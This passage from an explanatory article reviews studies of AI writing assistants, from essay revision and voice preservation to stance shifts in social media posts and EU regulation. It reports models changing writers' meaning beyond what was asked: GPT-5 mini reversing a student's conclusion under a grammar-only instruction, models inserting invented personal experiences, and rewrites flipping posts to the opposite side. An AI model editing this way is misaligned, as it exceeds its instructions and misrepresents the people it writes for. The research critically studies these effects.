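The lighter users rated their essays much as the control group did, but some of them still copied sentences from the chatbot. One had written a complete draft with a clear line of thought, which mentioned "laughing at a great joke with family" as something that costs nothing, and asked only for advice on making it clearer. The chatbot suggested a passage about spending time with loved ones, witnessing breathtaking moments and enjoying nature. The participant used it almost word for word in place of their own examples, including the joke.

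### Revising essays that students had already written

The trial could not show what the heavy users would have written without help, so Abdulhai and colleagues made that comparison with the 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021. Each student had written a first draft, received comments from an expert and then written a second draft. The researchers gave the first drafts to Claude Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, with and without the expert's comments, and compared the results with the students' own revisions.

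The researchers used five instructions. One told the model to revise the essay, and another to revise it for grammar. A third, which they call "minimal", told it to rewrite the essay at a similar length. That label is misleading, since a model told to rewrite an essay may change every sentence. A fourth told the model to treat the draft as a first paragraph and finish the essay, and the fifth told it to expand the ideas with more detail and depth.

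The researchers compared vocabularies with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as their word choices separate. The students' second drafts mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3 against their first drafts. With the general instruction to revise, Claude Haiku averaged 0.476, and GPT-5 mini scored nearly three times as high as the students. The models also changed the kinds of words in the essays far more than the students did:

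| Change from the first draft | Students' own revision | Models' general revision |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | usually under 5% | down 40–60% |
| Adjectives | usually under 5% | up 57–90% |
| Positive words | usually under 5% | up 37–54% |
| Words associated with trust | usually under 5% | up 17–53% |
| Negative words | usually under 5% | up 24–38% |

The last three rows come from a standard list that links English words to emotions. In one essay, a student described how friends had crashed on the way to a roommate's birthday party. Under the "minimal" instruction, GPT-5 mini added that the accident "has haunted me". When asked to expand the essay, it had the student remember how ordinary the trip had felt, "laughing, distracted, in a rush", although the student had not been in the car. These additions make the essay more emotional, but they also put false statements about the student's life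 into a text that would carry the student's name.

### A conclusion that changed under a grammar instruction

Another student argued firmly against self-driving cars. The student concluded that they "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help", would endanger everyone on the road and would cost too much, and that time and energy would be better spent on improving ordinary cars and educating drivers. The draft had a few errors, including a sentence that began with a lower-case letter.

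When asked to revise the essay for grammar, GPT-5 mini wrote that self-driving cars would probably be "more of a hindrance than a help in the near term". It kept the recommendation to improve ordinary cars and educate drivers, but limited it to "for now" and added that cautious, well-regulated testing should continue, which the student had never supported. It also weakened the student's earlier claim that existing tests were proving the technology more dangerous than its convenience was worth, writing instead that the tests "suggest" it "may" be.

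Together, these changes turned a general rejection of self-driving cars into an objection to adopting them too soon. None of them corrected a grammatical mistake. The model also introduced a factual error by listing Washington, D.C., among "several states" that were testing the cars. In their own second draft, the student expanded the argument about hackers but left the final paragraph unchanged.

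The student who wrote about the birthday crash was less decided at first. The first draft listed advantages and disadvantages and ended with the student wary of self-driving cars and unwilling to buy one. In revising it, the student opposed the technology more firmly, writing that society should not popularise it because it would make travellers less attentive and eliminate jobs. GPT-5 mini's general revision instead supported "continued development and careful integration". The first draft did not show which side the student would take, so a human editor might have asked before revising it toward either one.

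Abdulhai and colleagues found that the revisions tended to move essays towards support for self-driving cars, though their evidence for this is qualitative. A model asked to correct grammar also seems to change an essay's meaning more when it is given the expert's comments. The researchers measured changes in meaning with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.012 without the comments and by 0.033 with them. GPT-5 mini's edits moved them by 0.013 without the comments and by 0.042 with them.

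The comments may explain the difference. An expert commenting on a first draft is likely to recommend a clearer thesis or more support for a claim, and a model given this advice along with an instruction to fix the grammar may act on both. Someone who asks only for grammar corrections would probably get smaller changes than those in the most striking examples. The changes under the "minimal" instruction were large whether or not the model had the comments.

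### Asking a model to preserve the voice

In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) tested whether language models preserve a writer's voice when asked to. The study used 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, from a collection that includes Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of spoken life stories. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts, producing 2,700 versions. One prompt asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone", and the third simply to rewrite it.

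Van Nuenen compared the versions on 13 features that researchers use to describe style or identify authors. With the first prompt, all three models changed each feature in the same direction as one another. On average, contractions such as "can't" fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while words became longer and more varied. Commas rose from about 8 to 13 per story, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. In one story about a break-up, "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying", and a long, breathless sentence became several tidy ones.

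The models also changed how people told their stories. Words such as "because" became less common, while phrases such as "looking back" and abstract nouns such as "realization" became more common. Narrators who had described events as they happened now tended to reflect on them from a distance.

Removing the word "improve" made little difference. The average effect size across the 13 features, ignoring direction, was 1.11 with the first prompt and 1.16 when the prompt was only to rewrite. Asking the model to preserve the voice reduced it to 0.76:

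(1.11 − 0.76) / 1.11 = 0.32, or 32%

The reduction was 28% for Claude, 33% for Gemini and 38% for GPT-5.4, which had changed the stories least to begin with. These averages are rough, because van Nuenen calculated the effect size differently for three of the features. In 85% of cases, a feature still moved in the same direction as it had with the first prompt. For example, the main measure of vocabulary diversity still rose by 35% with the voice instruction, compared with 53% without it.

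### Why the instruction only partly worked

The prompt asked the model to improve the story and to keep the voice, two goals that conflict, and it did not suggest a different idea of improvement. If a model treats longer words and smoother sentences as better writing by default, a request to keep the voice may only make it apply that default more gently. The changes would then be smaller but in the same direction, which is mostly what van Nuenen found. The experiment cannot identify the source of the default, which could be the original training text, the later training on human preferences or other settings.

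Van Nuenen's more specific explanation is that users can limit what a model adds more easily than what it removes. The models had increased emotion words and word length, and the voice instruction cut these effects by about 55%. It cut the effects on first-person pronouns and on function words, the small grammatical words such as "the" and "of", by only 10–15%.

Other results fit this explanation less well. The models had removed contractions and cut back on descriptions of actions and perceptions. The voice instruction returned contractions to roughly their original level and almost completely restored the descriptions. Phrases of hindsight, which the models had added, remained common. Perhaps the models preserve what people readily recognise as voice, such as contractions and vivid action. Few writers could say how often they use "of" or "because", and a model may be no better at detecting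 such habits when instructed to preserve a voice.

Asking a model to preserve a writer's voice can also change that voice. One writer had messaged a troubled stranger online and felt "the purest form of happiness" at having improved someone's day. When instructed to preserve the writer's voice, Claude wrote of "the kind of happiness that settles over you softly" and added that "something inside me shifted". It seems to have treated a request to preserve emotional tone as a request to write more emotionally. Van Nuenen chose this example because the change was large, but Claude's versions also became more alike with the voice instruction than without it.

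To see how much of each writer's style survived, van Nuenen used stylistic measurements to match each rewritten story to the original it most resembled. With the first prompt, the method found the right original for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's versions, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for guessing. These low figures concern style alone, since a human reader could have matched most of the stories by topic.

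Embedding similarity between originals and rewrites averaged between 0.84 and 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts, and van Nuenen concludes that the models mainly changed form and not content. This result is compatible with the changes in meaning that Abdulhai and colleagues emphasise. Most personal stories take no position on a public question that a rewrite could reverse. Average similarity can also stay high when an essay keeps its topic and most of its arguments but reaches a different conclusion.

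Unlike the essay study, this one had no human revisions for comparison, so it cannot show whether a copy-editor given the same request would have changed less. It is also unclear which of these changes readers notice. But the models are newer than those that revised the student essays, and they similarly reduced contractions, pronouns and informality, so the earlier findings were probably not limited to older or smaller models.

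The experiment tested only a one-sentence instruction. People might keep more of their voice if they gave the model several samples of their writing, or asked it to mark errors without rewriting anything. For the parent writing to the school board, adding "keep it in my own voice" to a rough draft would probably help somewhat, but asking for a list of mistakes and correcting them by hand would leave fewer choices to the model.

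### More emotional words but weaker feelings

Emotion words rose by 14% in van Nuenen's stories with the first prompt, and both positive and negative words increased in the student essays. But AI weakened the feelings in tweets when Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal of Warwick Business School had a model paraphrase 50,000 tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021 within Twitter's character limit. Strongly positive tweets became less positive and strongly negative ones less negative (Maddox, 2026, *When AI Polishes Our Words, Does It Polish Away Our Feelings?*). The effect was somewhat stronger on negative tweets, so the average moved slightly towards the positive.

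This resembles softening, in which stances on both sides move towards neutral, but the researchers measured feeling rather than stance. A furious tweet demanding action on climate change can become polite and less forceful while still demanding the same thing. In the essay against self-driving cars, by contrast, the model changed the student's recommendation.

The findings on emotion seem to conflict largely because the studies measured it differently. Van Nuenen and Abdulhai's team counted words from a list of emotional terms. Ding and colleagues used GPT-4 to rephrase the tweets and a program called VADER to score them, according to the technology news site DIGIT. VADER estimates how positive or negative a text is overall and gives extra weight to signs of intensity such as capital letters and exclamation marks.

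Suppose someone writes, "This policy is a DISASTER!!!" A model might turn this into "This policy is deeply troubling and could damage the trust and safety of vulnerable communities." A count of emotional words would show an increase in emotion. A sentiment score would show a decrease, because the capitals and exclamation marks are gone and "trust" and "safety" partly offset the negative words. Most readers would probably find the second version calmer.

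The starting texts may also matter. Student essays are usually restrained, so a model that tends toward a moderately warm style would add feeling to them, but not to an angry tweet, which is already more emotional than that style. This cannot be the whole explanation, because many of van Nuenen's stories were already highly emotional and still gained emotion words.

With tweets, too, the softening persisted when Ding's team told the model to preserve the sentiment or to focus on correcting grammar, and when they used a more advanced model. Thousands of product reviews also lost both positive and negative sentiment when a model rephrased them.

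Some of the movement towards neutral could be an artefact of the scoring. VADER's scores are inexact, so the tweets with the most extreme scores will include some that it scored as more extreme than they were, and these would tend to score closer to the middle after any rewording. The researchers' last test makes it harder to attribute all of the movement to this. They repeated an earlier analysis of how the COVID-19 pandemic had affected feeling in climate tweets, using the original tweets and then the paraphrases. Maddox reports that several relationships kept their direction, but some effects became weaker. Random scoring errors alone would make such effects harder to detect but would not shrink them on average, so the model had probably removed some of the feeling that people had expressed.

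## Social media posts polished by AI

Ding's team found that tweets about climate change expressed weaker feeling after a model paraphrased them, but a calmer tweet can still take the same side. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured whether the stance changes too. They had language models write or rewrite posts on contested topics and scored the stance before and after. They then modelled what would happen to opinion in a social network whose members published the edited versions.

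LinkedIn used to offer a tool that rewrote draft posts to "enhance" them. On 30 July 2026 the company announced that it was replacing the tool with a proofreader, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (2026). It also dropped a similar tool for messages, according to Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool*, which quotes the company's product chief as saying that the new tool "proofreads your words, but does not change your voice". A proofreader leaves fewer choices to the model. But GPT-5 mini changed the conclusion of a student's essay when asked only to fix the grammar, so LinkedIn would have to test whether its proofreader changes a writer's stance as well as their voice.

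Removing the button doesn't stop people from pasting a draft into a chatbot. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Pangram, which makes AI detection software, flagged 40% of long LinkedIn posts and 30% of short ones as fully AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and the figures don't measure how many of those users supplied the opinion themselves.

### Two tasks, 13 topics and nine models

Press coverage in July 2026, such as The Next Web's *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (2026), described an earlier version of the paper, which tested four models. The latest version tests nine, from Google, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and OpenAI. Anyone can download eight of them, and most of those are fairly small. The ninth is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

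In the drafting task, a model turned a one-sentence argument from the web into a post. The arguments were about abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana legalisation, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms. In the improvement task, it rewrote an existing tweet about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. The two tasks covered 13 topics in total, since both included abortion.

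The system prompt told the model to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". The request was worded in three ways. For tweets, it asked the model to improve the post, make it more engaging, or write a more polished version. Each model answered each wording five times, producing 15 new versions of every text.

People had already labelled the original texts as for or against. For each topic, Tsirtsis and colleagues used embeddings to find the average position of the texts on each side, then scored any new text by how much closer it lay to one average than to the other. A score of 0 means against, 1 means in favour, and 0.5 is the dividing line. They combined five such classifiers, which together matched the human labels for about 87% of the tweets and 90% of the arguments. The bias of a single edit is the difference between the two scores:

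bias = score of the edited post − score of the original

In one tweet with a feminist hashtag, the writer remarked sarcastically that wanting a better world for everyone "makes me ugly". The tweet scored 0.704. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, replaced the sarcasm with a declaration of pride in being "unapologetically beautiful". The new version scored 0.965, and the difference between the two scores is a bias of 0.261.

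### What the scores measure

These scores measure the classifiers' confidence that a text is in favour, not how strongly it is argued, so a mild but clear sentence can score higher than a passionate but ambiguous one. Greater clarity alone wouldn't explain an average shift in one direction, though, because making everyone's position clearer would raise supporters' scores and lower opponents' scores, and the two changes would roughly cancel out.

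Tone could change a post's score without any change to its argument. If supporters of a cause tend to write cheerful posts and opponents angry ones, making a post more cheerful will move its score towards support. Religious language has a comparable effect on the atheism scores. A tweet joking about how often people asked whether the writer would become a vicar scored 0.231. Gemma 3 27B's version added a request for prayers and scored 0.061, though neither version contains any argument about atheism.

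Tsirtsis and colleagues checked their measure by adding a line such as "You lean conservative" to the instructions of Gemma 3 12B, a Google model. As the line became more conservative, the model's bias in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed. As the line became more liberal, the edits became more favourable to Clinton and more critical of Trump. This shows that the scores respond to real changes in slant. The check can't establish that a score of zero bias means a faithful edit, and the researchers acknowledge that they would need human judges for that.

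### Results by topic

Models from different companies mostly shifted posts in the same directions, so a user would not necessarily escape the bias by switching models. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the first version of the study, lists shifts in favour of gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty.

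Most of these positions are liberal ones in American politics, but a political lean doesn't explain every shift. Gemma 3 12B moved tweets in favour of every topic except atheism, including both Clinton and Trump. "Improving" a post may involve making it more positive about whatever it discusses, much as the restaurant keyboard favoured praise without anyone intending it. That would help explain the shift towards both politicians but hardly the one against the death penalty, so a political lean and a general push towards positivity are probably both at work.

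The most concrete results are the flip rates, the percentages of texts that the classifiers placed on one side before the edit and on the other side afterwards. Gemma 3 12B had some of the highest and GPT-5.6 Luna some of the lowest:

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, against to for | Gemma 3 12B, for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna, for to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Improving tweets** | | | | |
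| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| **Drafting from arguments** | | | | |
| Abortion | 43.5% | 2.2% | 18.6% | 2.2% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Nuclear energy | 27.3% | 0.5% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
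| Marijuana legalisation | 26.0% | 1.3% | 14.8% | 1.2% |
| Minimum wage | 10.2% | 1.8% | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| Cloning | 8.4% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| School uniforms | 7.3% | 4.5% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

Some of these flips will be classifier errors. The feminism classifiers were the least accurate, matching the human labels 82% of the time. But errors alone would not explain why flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other by a hundred to one. Some published examples are also unmistakable flips. Llama 3.1 8B turned a tweet with the hashtag "AbortionIsMurder" into one with "ProChoice". Ministral 3 8B, from the French company Mistral, turned a sarcastic tweet calling climate change a hoax into an appeal for climate action.

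In some model families, larger models flipped fewer posts, but in others they did not. On feminism, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model flipped 42% of critical tweets and its 8-billion-parameter model flipped 52%, but the larger of Alibaba's two Qwen models flipped more than the smaller (36% and 30%). On gun control, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had the highest rate, 37%, although it had one of the lower rates on feminism.

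### What leaving out the flips does to the estimate

The main estimates of bias exclude every flipped post because Tsirtsis and colleagues reasoned that a user would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicted what they meant. Excluding these posts makes the estimates more relevant to edits that people might accept, but it also removes the largest errors, most of which go in the direction of the bias.

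Suppose that ten tweets against some policy all score 0.2. A model moves six of them to 0.8 and four to 0.3. The average bias across all ten is

(6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.40

but after excluding the six that changed sides it is only 0.10. For Gemma 3 12B on feminism, the main estimate leaves out about three-fifths of the rewritten critical tweets, and so describes the model's more faithful edits. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the flips included, their conclusions about direction held.

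The number of flips that would reach the public depends on how carefully users read the AI's version before posting. Most would notice that "#ProChoice" had replaced "#AbortionIsMurder". If they were in a hurry, they might miss a subtler reversal, and the flip rate doesn't measure how many would. The tool's effect on published posts probably lies between the two estimates.

### A model's opinion and its edits

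Developers and researchers often test a model for political bias by asking for its opinion, but the answer only partly predicts how the model edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues had each model write a statement beginning "Regarding [topic], I believe that" and scored it the same way as the posts. Across all pairs of model and topic, the correlation between stated opinion and editing bias was 0.41, so stated opinion accounts for about 17% of the variation in editing bias (0.41 squared).

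The models tended to express a favourable opinion of atheism, yet shifted tweets against it. One tweet argued that God cannot exist because miracles are impossible, and Llama 3.1 8B rewrote it to suggest that calling miracles impossible limits God's power. Another claimed that Jesus "wasn't real", and in Gemma 3 12B's version his story "continues to inspire". Many of the pro-atheist tweets mock religion, and a model that makes a post more agreeable may remove the argument along with the mockery. GPT-5.6 Luna seems to avoid this, since its few flips on the topic go slightly in atheism's favour.

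### How a small shift could spread

To study the effect on a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model of opinion that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person starts with an initial view between 0 and 1. In every round they form a new view by averaging that initial view with what they hear from their neighbours in the network, except that here a language model has edited what the neighbours express:

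new view = λ × initial view + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' edited views

The person's stubbornness, λ, is the weight they keep giving to their initial view. If λ = 1, nobody influences them, and if λ = 0, they adopt the average of what they read.

The simplest version of the edit is a straight line:

*y* = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*v*

Here *x* is the view a person means to express, *y* is the view in the edited post, *v* is the position the language model treats as neutral, and *m* is the share of the person's own view that survives the edit. With *m* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.7, an opponent at 0.2 appears to be at 0.3, a strong supporter at 0.9 appears to be at 0.86, and someone at 0.7 is unaffected. The edit softens strong views on both sides, but it also favours supporters because *v* lies above the midpoint. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the language model to an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed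 opinion who is connected to every person in the network.

Suppose that the average initial view is 0.4, that everybody has a stubbornness of 0.3, and that everybody uses the editing tool. The one-off bias is how far a single round of editing moves the average post:

(1 − *m*)(*v* − average) = 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.06

People therefore read posts that average 0.46. They give these posts a weight of 0.7 and their initial views a weight of 0.3, which brings the average opinion to 0.442. In the next round they write from these new opinions, and the tool edits their posts again. The average published post is now 0.494, and the average opinion rises to 0.466. The increase shrinks each round, and the average opinion settles at about 0.495.

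For a network in which everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others, the researchers proved that the final shift is the one-off bias multiplied by an amplification factor:

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)) = 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.7 / 0.44 ≈ 1.59

Multiplying 0.06 by 1.59 gives about 0.095. A population that leaned moderately against something ends up almost evenly divided, although each edit moved the average post by only 0.06.

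The network amplifies the bias only when *m*(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which at *m* = 0.8 requires a stubbornness λ below about 0.44. If people gave their initial views a weight of 0.6, the final shift would be 0.035, less than the one-off bias.

### Simulations on real networks

For their simulations, Tsirtsis and colleagues replaced the straight line with curves fitted to Gemma 3 12B's edits on each topic. The main network, taken from Twitter, had 81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower links. In the basic setup, 40% of users started in favour and 60% against, average stubbornness was 0.3, and 60% of users always published the edited version.

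Without AI, average opinion stayed opposed to abortion, but it moved towards support as the share of users with the tool increased. Across topics, average opinion shifted further when the model's editing bias was larger. When the researchers varied the population's stubbornness and starting views, the shift was largest where opinion was almost evenly divided and the model's edits favoured the smaller side. At most, the shift was 8.9 times the one-off bias, compared with 9.2 in the first version of the paper.

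That maximum, 8.9, is a ratio, so a tiny one-off bias can produce a high multiple and still move opinion very little. It also seems to require unusually persuadable people. In the simple formula, the amplification factor cannot exceed (1 − λ)/λ, which is 2.3 when stubbornness (λ) is 0.3. To reach 8.9, people would have to give their initial views only about a tenth of the weight. The formula applies loosely to the simulations, where influence is uneven and the edits follow curves, but it suggests that 8.9 is far from typical. The simulations also used one of the models with the most biased edits, and GPT-5.6 Luna would presumably have produced smaller shifts.

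### Testing the assumptions

Real people are more stubborn about some issues than others. They may hold firm on abortion but follow their friends on school uniforms, and they may yield more as they become more isolated. No one uses an editing tool for every post, and someone who feels strongly about an issue may prefer to use their own words.

Tsirtsis and colleagues extended their model so that people became less stubborn the further their neighbours' posts were from their initial view, and less likely to use AI the further their own opinion was from the middle. The average opinion shifted more towards the language model's side when opinionated people gave up AI more readily, and less when people yielded more readily to disagreement. Both results are the opposite of what one might expect, a reason not to trust intuition about such a network. The researchers chose the strength of both tendencies,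 so the results show what could happen and don't estimate how people behave.

As a rough guide, the final shift in the worked example would fall from 0.095 to about 0.066 if only a random 60% of people used the tool.

The opinion model's most important assumption is that readers take every edited post at face value, as if the neighbour really held the view it expresses. Readers who suspect that a model polished a post may discount it, and LinkedIn's new button for reporting "AI slop" implies that many do suspect it. If readers in the worked example ignored half of each edit, the final shift would be about 0.057. In practice this is difficult, because readers see only the finished post and would have to guess which way the model had moved it. On the other hand, the opinion model may understate the shift because it ignores any change in the writer's own attitude, which the autocomplete experiments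 found.

Another weakness is that the simulations treat a classifier's confidence as a strength of opinion that people can average, so a friend's post shifts readers correspondingly more when its score rises from 0.70 to 0.96. Nobody has measured whether reading the "unapologetically beautiful" tweet would make people more feminist than reading the sarcastic one.

### Reasons for caution about mass persuasion

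Experiments show that chatbots can change people's opinions under favourable conditions. Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford, reviews this evidence in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). In the largest study Simon discusses, more than 42,000 people in Britain argued about politics with 19 language models, and their attitudes moved by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. As study participants, they gave the chatbots their attention. A polished post is also a single, static message, and conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than such messages.

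Simon argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view a person already holds is harder still. Getting attention is less of an obstacle for editing tools than for chatbots, because a polished post comes from a friend or colleague whose posts people already read. Changing existing views is just as hard. Most people have heard the arguments on abortion or gun control many times, and a slightly warmer post from an acquaintance competes with news, family and everything else in the feed.

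The audit is therefore good evidence that these models change the stance of posts, and the simulations show how such changes could accumulate if people influence one another in the assumed way. Neither is evidence that public opinion has moved, so Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on a real platform. The platform could give an editing tool to a random sample of its users and later survey their followers and those of users who didn't get it.

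### One line in Grok's instructions

A platform can also introduce a slant through the instructions it gives an AI. X, formerly Twitter, has a feature called "Explain this post", in which the language model Grok adds context to another user's post. The explanation influences how readers understand the post, though it isn't ghostwriting, because they know it comes from AI. X has published the feature's instructions, so researchers can test what each one does.

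Tsirtsis and colleagues selected 78 old tweets about abortion that were still online, half pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account. They sent each tweet to Grok five times with X's published instructions. Grok returned three short claims each time, 1,170 in total, and GPT-5.4 classified these as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

For pro-choice tweets, 35% of Grok's claims supported the tweet's stance and 10% opposed it. For pro-life tweets, a majority supported the stance and only 4% opposed it. The researchers estimate that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to back a pro-life tweet than a pro-choice one, with a 95% range of 9 to 38 points. It was also 4 points more likely to contradict a pro-choice tweet.

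This difference might have arisen because the pro-life tweets made more claims that Grok could support with a study or a news report. To find the cause, the researchers kept the tweets the same and removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. One guideline is to "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", where "based" is internet slang for unafraid of what others think. Including it raised the support gap by 20 points. Without it, neither gap was statistically significant.

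The guideline doesn't mention abortion or favour any party, and it tells Grok to remain objective. Grok may have treated the pro-choice position as the mainstream one to challenge. X may not have intended this result, and someone reading the guideline might not have predicted it. The audit covers one topic and only 39 tweets on each side, all from 2016 or earlier, so the guideline's effect on other subjects is unknown. But the same mechanism would work in a writing tool. A school district that told its comment-writing assistant to be "forward-looking" might find that the assistant favoured the merger.

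### What European law requires

The European Union regulates AI tools that can steer public opinion, mainly through the AI Act, which governs AI systems and the models behind them, and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* therefore oversimplifies the law, although no EU rule clearly requires an editing tool to preserve the user's stance.

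The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages, and an amending law in July 2026 postponed some of them. The law firm Cooley has summarized the new dates. The table shows each rule's status in December 2026 and the difficulties that Tsirtsis and colleagues see in applying it to a slanted edit.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: documentation of general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025 | Unclear whether providers must test for a slant in editing or disclose it |
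| AI Act: reduction of systemic risks from the largest models | Applies since August 2025 | A slanted edit probably does not count as a systemic risk |
| AI Act: marking and disclosure of AI content | Applies since August 2026, with a later date for some older systems | Covers few posts by ordinary users |
| AI Act: strict duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 for systems that influence voting | Covers only systems intended to influence votes |
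| Digital Services Act: reduction of systemic risks on very large platforms | Applies | Nobody has shown that slanted edits affect public debate |

The AI Act has also banned harmful manipulation and deception since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. That ban would be hard to apply to an accidental slant in an editing tool.

The marking rules are the most relevant to ordinary users. Providers must add a machine-readable mark to content their systems generate or alter. Since 2 December 2026, this has also applied to systems that were on the market before August. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026) lists an exception for standard editing, such as correcting spelling and grammar. A tool that makes a post more engaging does more than that, so its output would probably need a mark. LinkedIn's new proofreader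 might fall under the exception, depending on how much it changes.

Anyone who publishes AI-generated text on matters of public interest must also disclose that fact, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A person who reads a polished post before publishing it under their own name would often qualify for this exception. Even a perfect label would show only that AI had helped. The board considering the school merger would still not know that the model had added the praise for the merger to the parent's comment.

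The Digital Services Act looks more promising. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X and LinkedIn, to assess and reduce risks to freedom of expression, civic discourse and elections. Posts can contribute to these risks without being false or illegal. But Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a court would treat slanted edits as a systemic risk without proof that they cause harm.

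The same law gives approved researchers access to platform data, which could supply some of that proof. But the paper also expresses doubt that the EU will enforce the law effectively against large American companies. It cites a report that every platform has withdrawn from a commitment to develop and fund an independent body that would help researchers obtain data.

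## Whether AI help makes people's writing more alike

A model can shift many people's texts in the same direction without making them more alike. Suppose three parents write comments that score 2, 4 and 6 on a seven-point scale of support for the school merger. If a model raises each score by one, to 3, 5 and 7, the comments differ as much as before. If it softens them to 3, 4 and 5, they differ less, and if it amplifies them to 1, 4 and 7, they differ more. Homogenisation means that different people's texts differ less from one another, so researchers can detect it only by comparing many people's texts.

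Texts can become more alike in style, ideas or opinions. To study style, researchers measure how much features such as vocabulary and sentence length vary between writers. To study ideas, they count the distinct points and examples across the whole group's texts. To study opinions, they have to judge which side each text takes and how strongly. They can infer little about opinions from evidence about style, since fifty parents could write in the same courteous prose while half of them oppose a school merger.

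AI help can also improve each text while making the texts more alike. One parent's draft comment to a school board might mention a bus stop on a road with no pavement, another a child who gets carsick, and another a grandmother who can only walk to the nearer school. If a model turns each draft into a polished paragraph about "transport and family logistics", every comment may read better, but the board learns less from the three together.

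### Less variation in style

The largest study of style is *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. It consists of three studies using seven datasets and more than 880,000 texts.

Most of those texts come from a comparison of writing before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers collected 318,490 stories from Reddit, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science papers. For each month, they calculated how much writing complexity scores varied between texts, and used detection software to estimate how many AI had written. After the release, the variance declined faster than before among the Reddit stories and the papers' abstracts, although the abstracts had already been growing more alike. Among the news articles, it dropped sharply at the release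 and then declined slightly.

A rise in detected AI use also predicted a later fall in variance for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for the news articles. The Reddit result is fragile because the test estimated about 40 coefficients from 83 months of data. Even a reliable prediction would not prove that AI caused the change. For example, a shift in who posts stories on Reddit could have affected both AI use and variance.

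Sourati and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, using neutral instructions such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. They report that rewriting reduced the variance of writing complexity by 21–50%. Nine of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and dataset in their main results fell within that range. The variance fell by less in two others, and rose by 23% when Llama corrected the grammar of abstracts.

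Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a percentage fall in variance overstates how much closer the texts moved to one another. The standard deviation is easier to interpret:

remaining standard deviation = √(1 − fall in variance)

A 21% fall gives √0.79 = 0.89 and a 50% fall gives √0.50 = 0.71, so the texts' typical distance from the average shrank by between 11% and 29%. This is a moderate narrowing of one aspect of style, and it is consistent with newer models revising students' essays and personal stories in a common direction.

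### What the retained content implies

The rewrites stayed close to the originals in meaning, with 87% of the embedding similarity scores above 0.95. In one story, a narrator tied to a chair hears the leather straps creak and can still twist from side to side. The researchers requested versions for clarity, fluency and plain language, and all of them kept the straps, the creaking and the twisting.

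If the models preserved the content, the fall in variance concerns how people write and is not evidence that their opinions converged. Zhivar Sourati claims more broadly in a University of Southern California news release that people's "distinct linguistic style, perspective, and reasoning strategies become homogenized" when they use the same models. The rewriting experiment supports only the part about style.

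Sourati's study also doesn't establish that a model preserves a writer's views. High similarity scores could hide a reversed conclusion, as in van Nuenen's study, and stories and abstracts rarely take a side. Sourati's team compared each rewrite only with its own original, so we don't know how two speeches on opposite sides of the same bill would have scored.

### What style reveals about a writer

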